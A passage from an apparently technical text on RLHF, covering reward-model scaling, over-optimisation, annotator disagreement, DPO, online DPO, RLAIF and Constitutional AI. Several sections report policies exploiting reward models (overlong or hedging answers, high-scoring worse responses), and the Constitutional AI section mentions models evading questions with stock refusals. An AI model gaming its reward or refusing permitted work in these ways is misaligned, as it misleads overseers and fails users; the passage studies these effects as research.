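Doubling the number of comparisons raises the reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point, and doubling the model's size raises it by half a point. The formula behind these estimates did not fit a summarization dataset, where accuracy changed abruptly between small and large models. Meta's reward models were still improving when the company ran out of new labels.

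Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured the gain from doubling the data on four public datasets, with reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. The gain depended heavily on the dataset and was largest on SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, at 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, on helpfulness and harmlessness, was much more redundant, and 10% to 25% of it gave over 95% of the full set's accuracy. Larger reward models gained less from each doubling.

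Those figures come from test pairs drawn from the same dataset as the training pairs. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, adding data from the same source often didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them. The dataset's subject mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback gave the best scores on chat at every sample size, HH-RLHF on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. Shen, Sharma and Qin report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. That can't have been true for reasoning, where HH-RLHF led throughout, so a small dataset outperforms a larger one only when it suits the task.

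Whether more comparisons improve a reward model also depends on the type of preference. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters trained on 15 million preference pairs from public forums. The models got steadily better at detecting deceptive features in an answer as data and model size increased, and the larger models also became good at questions with definite answers. Performance on subjective preferences, where people's tastes differ, showed no trend with either data or model size.

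Adding unlabelled prompts has worked less well. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance added 5 million new prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then fell. The reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 was meant to indicate that the response was better. Responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read these responses and found that many were worse than the references, and that the highest-scoring ones exploited the reward model most blatantly. The responses also became less varied as training went on.

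Hou and colleagues saw the same plateau with more than 200,000 prompts. The reward model's score kept rising while results on mathematics and code levelled off early. Sampling more responses per prompt helped up to about four, then gave diminishing returns. For training the reward model, they found that new questions helped more than extra answers to old ones, at least for mathematics, where the labels marked answers as right or wrong.

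They also varied the size of the policy. With a fixed 32B reward model, RLHF raised average reasoning scores by 4.4% for a 9B policy but only 1.9% for a 200B one. A larger policy starts with better responses, so it has less to gain, and its remaining mistakes may be ones that a 32B reward model can't detect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The reward model also learned partly from answers marked right or wrong, so the results reflect reward-model training in general more than human preference alone. The results still suggest that a developer who scales up the policy has to improve the reward model too.

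### Over-optimisation

The ByteDance result is a case of over-optimisation. Measuring over-optimisation with human labellers would require new labels at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a model in place of human labellers. They took the 6B reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

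They did this in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, with no training of the policy. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score *R* followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

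The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is not the one in the KL penalty. Roughly, α is how quickly optimisation improves results at the start, and β is how quickly it begins to harm them. For best-of-*n* the divergence is exactly log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so a table can show the shape of the curve, here with invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses sampled (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
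|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, most of the benefit comes from the first 16 samples, and beyond 150, drawing more samples makes the chosen response worse. The proxy's score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score won't notice the decline.

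Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with two kinds of error. The first is noise in the proxy's score. Picking high-scoring responses partly means picking ones whose scores are inflated by noise, which makes each step less productive but would never cause a decline. The second kind causes the decline, and it occurs on responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better among the labelled pairs, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will eventually write answers far longer than any labeller wanted. Gao and colleagues had seen this happen with InstructGPT models.

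Larger reward models performed better, with β falling smoothly and roughly logarithmically as size increased. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times gave no improvement, while collecting four times as many new ones gave a substantial one. By contrast, Kopiczko and colleagues found that training benefited greatly from repeating long reasoning demonstrations. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one, which agrees with Hou and colleagues' later finding, but it did not over-optimise any sooner.

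Gao and colleagues found that changing the size of the KL penalty changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but not the gold score it reached at a given distance. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The experiment used GPT-3 models, and its gold standard was also a model, so it left out the errors people make. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across model sizes and alignment methods, including DPO.

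Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, they prove that under simple assumptions the achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller term sets the limit. A policy that stays too close to the reference model doesn't make full use of the labels, while one that moves further from it than log *M* allows starts to exploit the reward model's errors. The safe distance therefore grows only logarithmically with the size of the dataset.

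Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, a curve in √(log *M*) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for steeply diminishing returns. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the gain may come from more varied prompts rather than more labels. The researchers selected among sampled responses instead of training a policy, and they left tests with human labels to future work.

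### When annotators disagree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so the dataset usually doesn't show which ones labellers would disagree on.

Experts disagree about as often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. People are also not fully consistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% where they had called it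 slightly better. The sample is small and the topic, how an assistant should use what it remembers about someone, is fairly personal. Still, the result suggests that some apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals being unsure of their own preferences.

Reward models are also least accurate on these close comparisons. On Meta's helpfulness test, the helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice on 80.7% of pairs marked significantly better and 54.7% of those marked negligibly better or unsure, barely above chance.

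The research-report paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical ceiling for any model trained on their labels, and its own model reached 65.7%. The ceiling may be higher. If every pair were equally contentious and each expert chose the more popular response 83% of the time, two experts would agree on about 72% of pairs (0.83² + 0.17²), close to the observed rate. But a model that always chose the more popular response would match a single expert 83% of the time. The limit would be 71% only if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. InstructGPT's reward models, which predicted the choices of the labellers who trained them with 72.4% accuracy, may also have had room to improve.

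Random labelling errors reduce the reward model's accuracy surprisingly little. Shen, Sharma and Qin swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of training pairs, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. The Bradley–Terry formula helps to explain why. If people really prefer the first Moon account 73% of the time and 30% of the labels are flipped at random, it is marked as preferred in 59% of the recorded comparisons. The reward model still scores it higher, but the difference between the scores shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.37. The researchers observed this effect, with predicted probabilities clustering around 50%. With the same KL penalty, a smaller difference in score changes the policy less, so noise can weaken training even when accuracy remains high.

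Errors that all labellers share are harder to correct, because more labels reinforce them. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated the answer that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model may have learned to reward hedging in general.

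A single reward score has to average over real differences of opinion. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons from four-fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6%, so these contractors had similar preferences, though a wider public might not. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean up preference data, concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or not shared even when annotators follow a detailed protocol, and it questions whether one reward model can capture them all. Where a response affects a minority group, Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving that group's labels more weight. This requires a decision about whose preferences should count, which more data cannot settle.

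### Keeping the reward model accurate

The most direct remedy for over-optimisation is to label the current policy's responses and update the reward model. Meta did this weekly for Llama 2, because it found that a reward model could quickly lose accuracy on responses from a policy it had not seen. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If the policy covers the same total distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

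$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Two stages add 0.69β*d* and four add 1.39β*d*, so every doubling of the number of stages brings the same gain. This assumes that α and β stay the same from one stage to the next and that the distances add up, neither of which the paper tested. Training in stages also means that human labelling must continue during training, because the old comparisons describe an earlier policy and each stage needs new ones.

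A correction that needs no new labels would therefore be valuable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reward model learns from the SFT model's responses but has to score those of a changing policy, so even unlimited labels on the SFT model's responses might not lead to the best policy. The paper's method repeatedly refits the reward model to suit the current policy, using the comparisons already collected. It reached a higher final reward than standard PPO, which stagnated.

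A larger reward model is the other standard remedy, though it is less reliable for matters of taste. Hou and colleagues improved their policies on mathematics, science and code by replacing a 9B reward model with a 32B one, but the smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese. They suggest that the larger one overfitted noise in the human preferences.

Developers can also choose prompts on which the reward model is harder to exploit. Shen, Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of their new prompts with the lowest reward scores, and began training with code and mathematics, where tests and known answers could check the responses. Together, these changes raised the score on their own test set by 1.1 points over training on the original million prompts. In their comparisons, automatic checks were the hardest to exploit, followed by a reward model that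 compared responses with a correct answer, and then one that compared them only with another model's best response. Most open-ended requests have no correct answer to compare with.

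## DPO on fixed preference pairs

DPO has the same objective as RLHF, but trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It can do this because the best policy under the KL-penalised objective has a known formula, which Rafailov and colleagues rearranged into a loss on preference pairs.

### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For one prompt *x*, RLHF maximises the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − βρ(*y*) over the policy's responses, where ρ(*y*) is the log-ratio log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). The derivation starts from the reference model's probabilities, reweighted by reward:

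$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising term *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for *r* and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\,\rho(y)\big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

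The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*.

Developers can't compute *Z*(*x*), but taking logarithms of the first formula gives the reward in terms of ρ\*, the log-ratio for the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain β log *Z*(*x*), so it cancels. Putting the policy in training, π<sub>θ</sub>, in place of π\* and taking the negative logarithm of the predicted probability gives the DPO loss:

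$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with β times the log-ratio ρ in place of each score. Rafailov and colleagues call this product the implicit reward. They prove that it can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, which doesn't affect preferences between responses to that prompt.

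In the pair of Moon accounts, the one about the rocket and the suits is preferred to the one about orbital mechanics, and β is 0.1 in this example. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero. If training moves them to +2 for the preferred account and −1 for the rejected one, the preferred account becomes 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected one about a third as likely.

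| | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, rejected | β × difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Both fall | −2 | −5 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although the preferred account in the last row is 7.4 times less likely than at the start. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so DPO can make the preferred account less likely without increasing the loss, which is one of its main weaknesses.

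Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less influence. In the example, this weight falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weight.

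### What DPO saves

Unlike PPO, DPO needs no reward model, critic or sampling during training. Each update only computes the probabilities of two finished responses. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its probabilities once in advance, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

DPO needs the same comparisons as RLHF, so each human-labelled pair costs the same. RLHF may get more out of each label, because its reward model can also score responses to unlabelled prompts, whereas standard DPO learns only from prompts with labelled pairs.

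Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) is a variant that does change what people have to supply. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single responses, each labelled desirable or undesirable, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. With ρ again standing for the response's log-ratio, the loss for one example is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big) & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))\big) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

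The baseline *z*<sub>0</sub> replaces the second response. It is a rough estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, found by pairing each prompt in a small batch with another prompt's response. The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> compensate for unequal numbers of labels. For data with one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making λ<sub>D</sub> 10 to 15 times as large as λ<sub>U</sub>.

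The researchers split each preference pair into two single examples to compare KTO and DPO on the same data. KTO after SFT was competitive with DPO after SFT on models from about 1 to 30 billion parameters. A 7B model trained on UltraFeedback scored 53.5% on the maths benchmark GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO, compared with 39.0% after SFT alone. Llama 7B still did better with KTO than with DPO when the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

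Using only one response per prompt cut the training data for Mistral 7B by 72%. Trained on this smaller set with KTO, the model had a win rate of 63.1% against the dataset's own target responses, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the result is evidence that KTO can match DPO with less data, but weaker evidence that KTO is better.

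KTO needs a person to read one response instead of two, and users can rate responses while using a product. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe such data as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. But the labels in these experiments came from preference datasets, with the winner of each pair counted as desirable. A response can win its pair and still be poor, and the experiments don't show how well KTO works with ratings from ordinary users.

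KTO may also reduce the need for demonstrations. Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO, but models trained with DPO alone tended to produce rambling answers and entire made-up conversations.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs, with no human labels, and also served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs covering several methods and settings, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO could use the classifier's score directly. This task therefore tested how well each method optimised the objective, separately from how well it learned human preferences.

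The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using human preferences from an earlier project called TL;DR. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6B model. In GPT-4's comparisons with human-written summaries, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). PPO's results fell sharply at higher temperatures, while DPO's were much more stable. Further SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve results.

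People who compared DPO's and PPO's summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. The raters agreed with one another on only 65% of these comparisons, so this result is weaker evidence for DPO than the sentiment result. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when prompted to pick the better summary, and 54% when the prompt also mentioned conciseness. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

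The third task was single-turn dialogue, using 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. DPO matched or beat sampling 128 responses and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, and it was the only computationally efficient method to improve on the preferred responses in the test set. The researchers used the best of 128 samples as a rough stand-in for PPO because the public PPO model they tried never beat the base Pythia 2.8B.

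DPO's early reputation for matching PPO rested on one synthetic task and one summarisation dataset. Lambert reports that DPO performed slightly worse than PPO in later controlled comparisons. The researchers who introduced DPO had also asked whether it might over-optimise, because its dialogue win rate dipped slightly late in training.

### Pairs from other models

Developers often run DPO on public datasets, whose responses came from other models. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), UltraFeedback's builders had several language models answer each prompt and used GPT-4 to select the preferred response.

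Fixed preference pairs, like other off-policy data, may not include the policy's own mistakes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyses a single update and finds that DPO raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning is higher than the current policy implies. The data provides no training signal for responses that never appear in it.

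The original remedy is to fine-tune the policy on the preferred responses before DPO, which makes it more likely to write text like the dataset's. Another is to include the policy's own responses in the dataset. Lambert says the data for Tülu 3, from late 2024, mixed completions from the model being trained with completions from many other models, and that researchers at the time considered this necessary.

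Two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, followed a different theory called Delta Learning, which holds that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than who wrote them. Both took their preferred responses from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Their success suggests that not every DPO dataset needs the policy's own responses, but it doesn't show which approach is better, because their earlier training differed from Tülu 3's.

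### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In practice, both responses often lose probability, as in the last row of the worked example. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability. The lost probability has to go to other responses. This is harmless if they are as good as the preferred ones, but the DPO loss doesn't control which responses gain probability.

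Razin and colleagues first showed the effect on prompts with one-word answers. They trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No", averaged across ten runs, fell by as much as 0.84, from 0.85 to 0.01. Much of that probability went to "Yes". When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

"Unintentional Unalignment" reports an experiment that used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. DPO instead cut the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training often made one refusal less likely in favour of another, and this made refusals in general less likely. Because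 the models wrote these responses themselves, the result also shows that on-policy data alone don't prevent likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less likely during training.

Similarity between the two responses explains much of this. If *H*(*y*) is the sum of the internal vectors that the model computes while processing a response, Razin and colleagues score each pair by

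$$\text{CHES} = H(y_w)\cdot H(y_l) - \lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected response tends to lower that of the preferred one too. On UltraFeedback, training on the highest-scoring pairs caused severe displacement, while training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised the preferred responses' probability. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the effect.

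Filtering by a length-adjusted version of this score stopped the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than adding an SFT term to the loss did. The filter kept only 5% of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but displacement returned above that. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs costs little if a model labelled them but a great deal if people did, so a developer who pays for human labels would do better to choose clearly different responses before labelling.

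The SFT term, the more common remedy, adds the ordinary imitation loss on the preferred response to keep its probability from falling. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) studied it on Qwen3.5 4B, using 647 synthetic pairs about financial filings and a form of DPO that averages log-probabilities over a response's length. The preferred responses stayed about as likely as before, and more than 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from the rejected ones becoming less likely.

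Yuan then measured accuracy on three tasks. It fell by 0.55 percentage points on extracting fields from a filing, 3.5 points on writing tool calls, and 30 points on choosing a category label for a request. The preference data had covered neither extraction nor labelling. Most of the preferred responses were long analyses rather than short labels, which may explain the large drop in labelling accuracy, but three tasks are too few to show that format was the cause. The study also had no run without the SFT term, so it is unclear which part of the loss caused the drops. The results do show that a model can lose an ability even when the preferred responses keep their probability.

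A third option is to change the loss. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss is equally consistent with an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Under that objective, the best policy cuts each response in a pair to at most 37% (1/e) of its reference probability if some response outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward. Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides β by each response's current probability ratio. If the preferred response becomes half as likely, its β doubles, which counteracts the fall. In their tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed competitively with DPO.

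How much this displacement matters depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to these problems are correct, so probability lost by the preferred responses is likely to go to wrong ones. Open-ended requests have many good answers, so displacement can be harmless. Some displacement is also expected, because a policy that began by imitating the preferred responses has to make them less likely in order to change.

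### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured how a policy exploits a learned reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but too much training still makes the responses worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR preferences. They compared DPO with two related losses, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. A small β lets the policy move far from the reference model (a wide KL budget).

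For all three losses, GPT-4's win rates against the dataset's summaries rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, *d*(α − β log *d*), also fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in *d* did about equally well. With wide budgets, the policies performed best after only 25% of the data and then got worse. Win rates also rose and then fell as displacement, the drop in the preferred responses' likelihood, increased.

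This happens because the pairs cover a tiny fraction of possible responses and leave the rest almost unconstrained. Suppose only three Moon accounts are possible, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference model, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely, even if it gives nearly all its probability to C, which nobody has judged. In RLHF, the reward model would at least score C when the policy wrote it, though the score might be wrong.

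In these experiments, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had much relation to the DPO models' win rate. A developer therefore has to generate responses at intervals during training and have people or a judge compare them.

A larger β and earlier stopping both limit over-optimisation. The 1B model over-optimised almost at once, and the 6.9B model much less. IPO helps because it replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, (*m* − 1)², where *m* is β times the gap between the log-ratios. DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap, whereas IPO's loss starts to rise once *m* passes 1. The 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. Penalising length did not solve the problem, although DPO policies tend to exploit length.

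### New pairs every round

Iterative and online DPO replace the fixed pairs with new ones as training goes on. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have an annotator mark the better response in each pair.
3. Update the policy by minimising the DPO loss on the new pairs.
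4. Repeat with the updated policy.

People usually call this iterative DPO when there are a few large rounds and online DPO when the batches are small and frequent, but the terms overlap.

Collecting new preference pairs after each round of training helps because the starting policy may rarely write the best kind of response. If only one in a thousand of its explanations about the Moon suits a six-year-old, about one pair in 500 contains such an explanation. If the first round makes these explanations ten times as common, about one new pair in 50 will contain one, and the next round of labels will be more informative.

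Kim and colleagues quantify this with a coverage number *C*, which is larger when the starting policy's samples reveal less about the best policy. In the worst case, any method limited to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of *C*/ε² labels to reach an error of ε. Online DPO needs about *C* log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 therefore takes 100*C* labels with fixed pairs and 2.3*C* with online DPO. The proof assumes a simple class of policies, large enough batches and an annotator whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so these figures don't predict how many labels a real model would need. In their experiments on language models, online DPO outperformed the offline version and kept improving from round to round.

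Achieving these gains makes DPO less simple, because the policy has to generate text during training again and its new responses have no labels. People can label them, but each round of training then has to wait for the labels. A language model can label the pairs much faster, which makes the procedure a form of RLAIF. A reward model trained on the original human pairs can also label the new ones, as in D2PO, a variant Lambert describes. This brings back the reward model that DPO was designed to remove, along with its errors on unfamiliar responses. Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degenerate outputs.

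Only the simpler update remains, with no critic and no policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO. The number of rounds then largely determines whether people can do the labelling. Kim and colleagues prove, in the same simplified setting, that carefully choosing which responses to compare can reduce the number of rounds to two. Two rounds would be far more practical for human annotators than a new batch after every update.

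## RLAIF and labels from a model

An AI labeller makes frequent rounds of labelling practical, but its labels only approximate human ones. Liu, Shi and Sun describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person would prefer a response with the probability that the AI labeller prefers it. The outcome depends on how well the two probabilities match and on what the policy learns where they differ.

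### How a model labels a pair

Lee and colleagues prompted their labeller with instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and a closing line such as "Preferred Summary=". They then rescaled the labeller's probabilities for "1" and "2" to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.56 for "1" and 0.14 for "2", with the rest spread over other tokens, become a preference of 80% for the first response and 20% for the second.

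The researchers can first ask the labeller to explain which summary is better, considering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They then add its explanation to the prompt and read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as before.

The researchers then repeat the procedure with the two responses swapped and average the results. If *q*(*a*, *b*) is the rescaled probability of "1" when response *a* comes first, the label for *y*<sub>1</sub> over *y*<sub>2</sub> is

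$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,q(y_1, y_2) + 1 - q(y_2, y_1)\,\big]$$

If the labeller gives the Moon account about the rocket and the suits an 80% preference when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the label is the average, 0.70. A labeller influenced only by order, which gave 90% to whichever account came first, would score this account 0.9 and then 0.1. Those scores average to 0.5, which is a tie.

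The reward model trains on this fraction directly:

$$\text{loss} = -t\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The loss is lowest when the score difference Δ equals log(*t*/(1 − *t*)), which is 0.85 for a label *t* of 0.70. A single human choice amounts to a label of 1 or 0, and by itself it always pushes the two scores further apart. Only conflicting choices on similar pairs limit the gap. A fractional label expresses uncertainty about a pair directly, so it can limit the gap without conflicting choices.

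The wording of the prompt affects how often a model's labels match human ones, and a longer prompt can lower agreement. On summaries, Google's PaLM 2 Large matched the human annotator's choice 76.1% of the time when asked a plain question, and 78.0% when given detailed instructions and a reasoning step. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions, without the reasoning step, lowered agreement to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 sampled explanations also lowered it, to between 72.8% and 76.2%. On harmlessness, however, two worked examples gave the best result, 72.1%. A developer can only learn which prompt works best by checking the model's labels against human ones, and Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 labelled pairs per task to do so.

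The labeller's 78.0% agreement is close to the rate at which human annotators agree with one another on the same summary dataset, which is 73% to 77%. The comparison probably favours the labeller, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been very confident.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced RLAIF as a way to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. They started with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only to be helpful, and that often complied with harmful requests.

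The method begins with self-critique. The helpful model answers a prompt written to draw out harmful content. The researchers then pick one of 16 written principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer by that principle and then rewrite it. In their example, the model first recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the revised answer advises against it. The researchers repeat the cycle to get four revisions per prompt.

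They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. This phase is SFT on model-written demonstrations. The critiques often contained inaccurate or overstated points. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The researchers kept the critique step partly because it shows some of the reasoning behind a revision.

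The second phase is RLAIF. The fine-tuned model generates two responses to each harmful prompt, and a separate pretrained model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". That model's probabilities of answering "(A)" or "(B)" become a fractional label, much as in Lee and colleagues' later procedure. Bai and colleagues mixed these harmlessness labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning.

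Fractional labels worked much better than labels forced to 0 or 1. But when the model reasons before labelling, its explanation usually ends by naming the better response, and it then gives that option a probability close to 1. The researchers therefore limited the labels to between 0.40 and 0.60. By the formula for Δ, a label of 0.99 requires a gap of 4.6 between the two scores, while a label of 0.60 requires only 0.41. Without the limit, the policies learned to give more extreme responses.

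Crowd workers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter models less harmful than equally helpful models trained with RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The resulting models also almost never evaded a question, whereas the RLHF models often gave stock refusals.

This doesn't establish that AI labels were better than human ones. The workers who labelled the older harmlessness data chose whichever response was less harmful, which tended to reward evasion. The workers in the final test were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the RLHF models were judged by a different standard from the one used to train them. They also started reinforcement learning from a pretrained model, while the constitutional models had already been through SFT on the revisions.

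AI labels didn't prevent over-optimisation either. Policies trained too much became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and thought that behaviour improved. With human labels, the same correction would have required new instructions for the workers and a new round of comparisons.

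### What people still supply

Constitutional AI removed human labels for one of the two qualities it trained. The amounts of human and model-written data show how much remained.

| Input | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to draw out harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | 0 |
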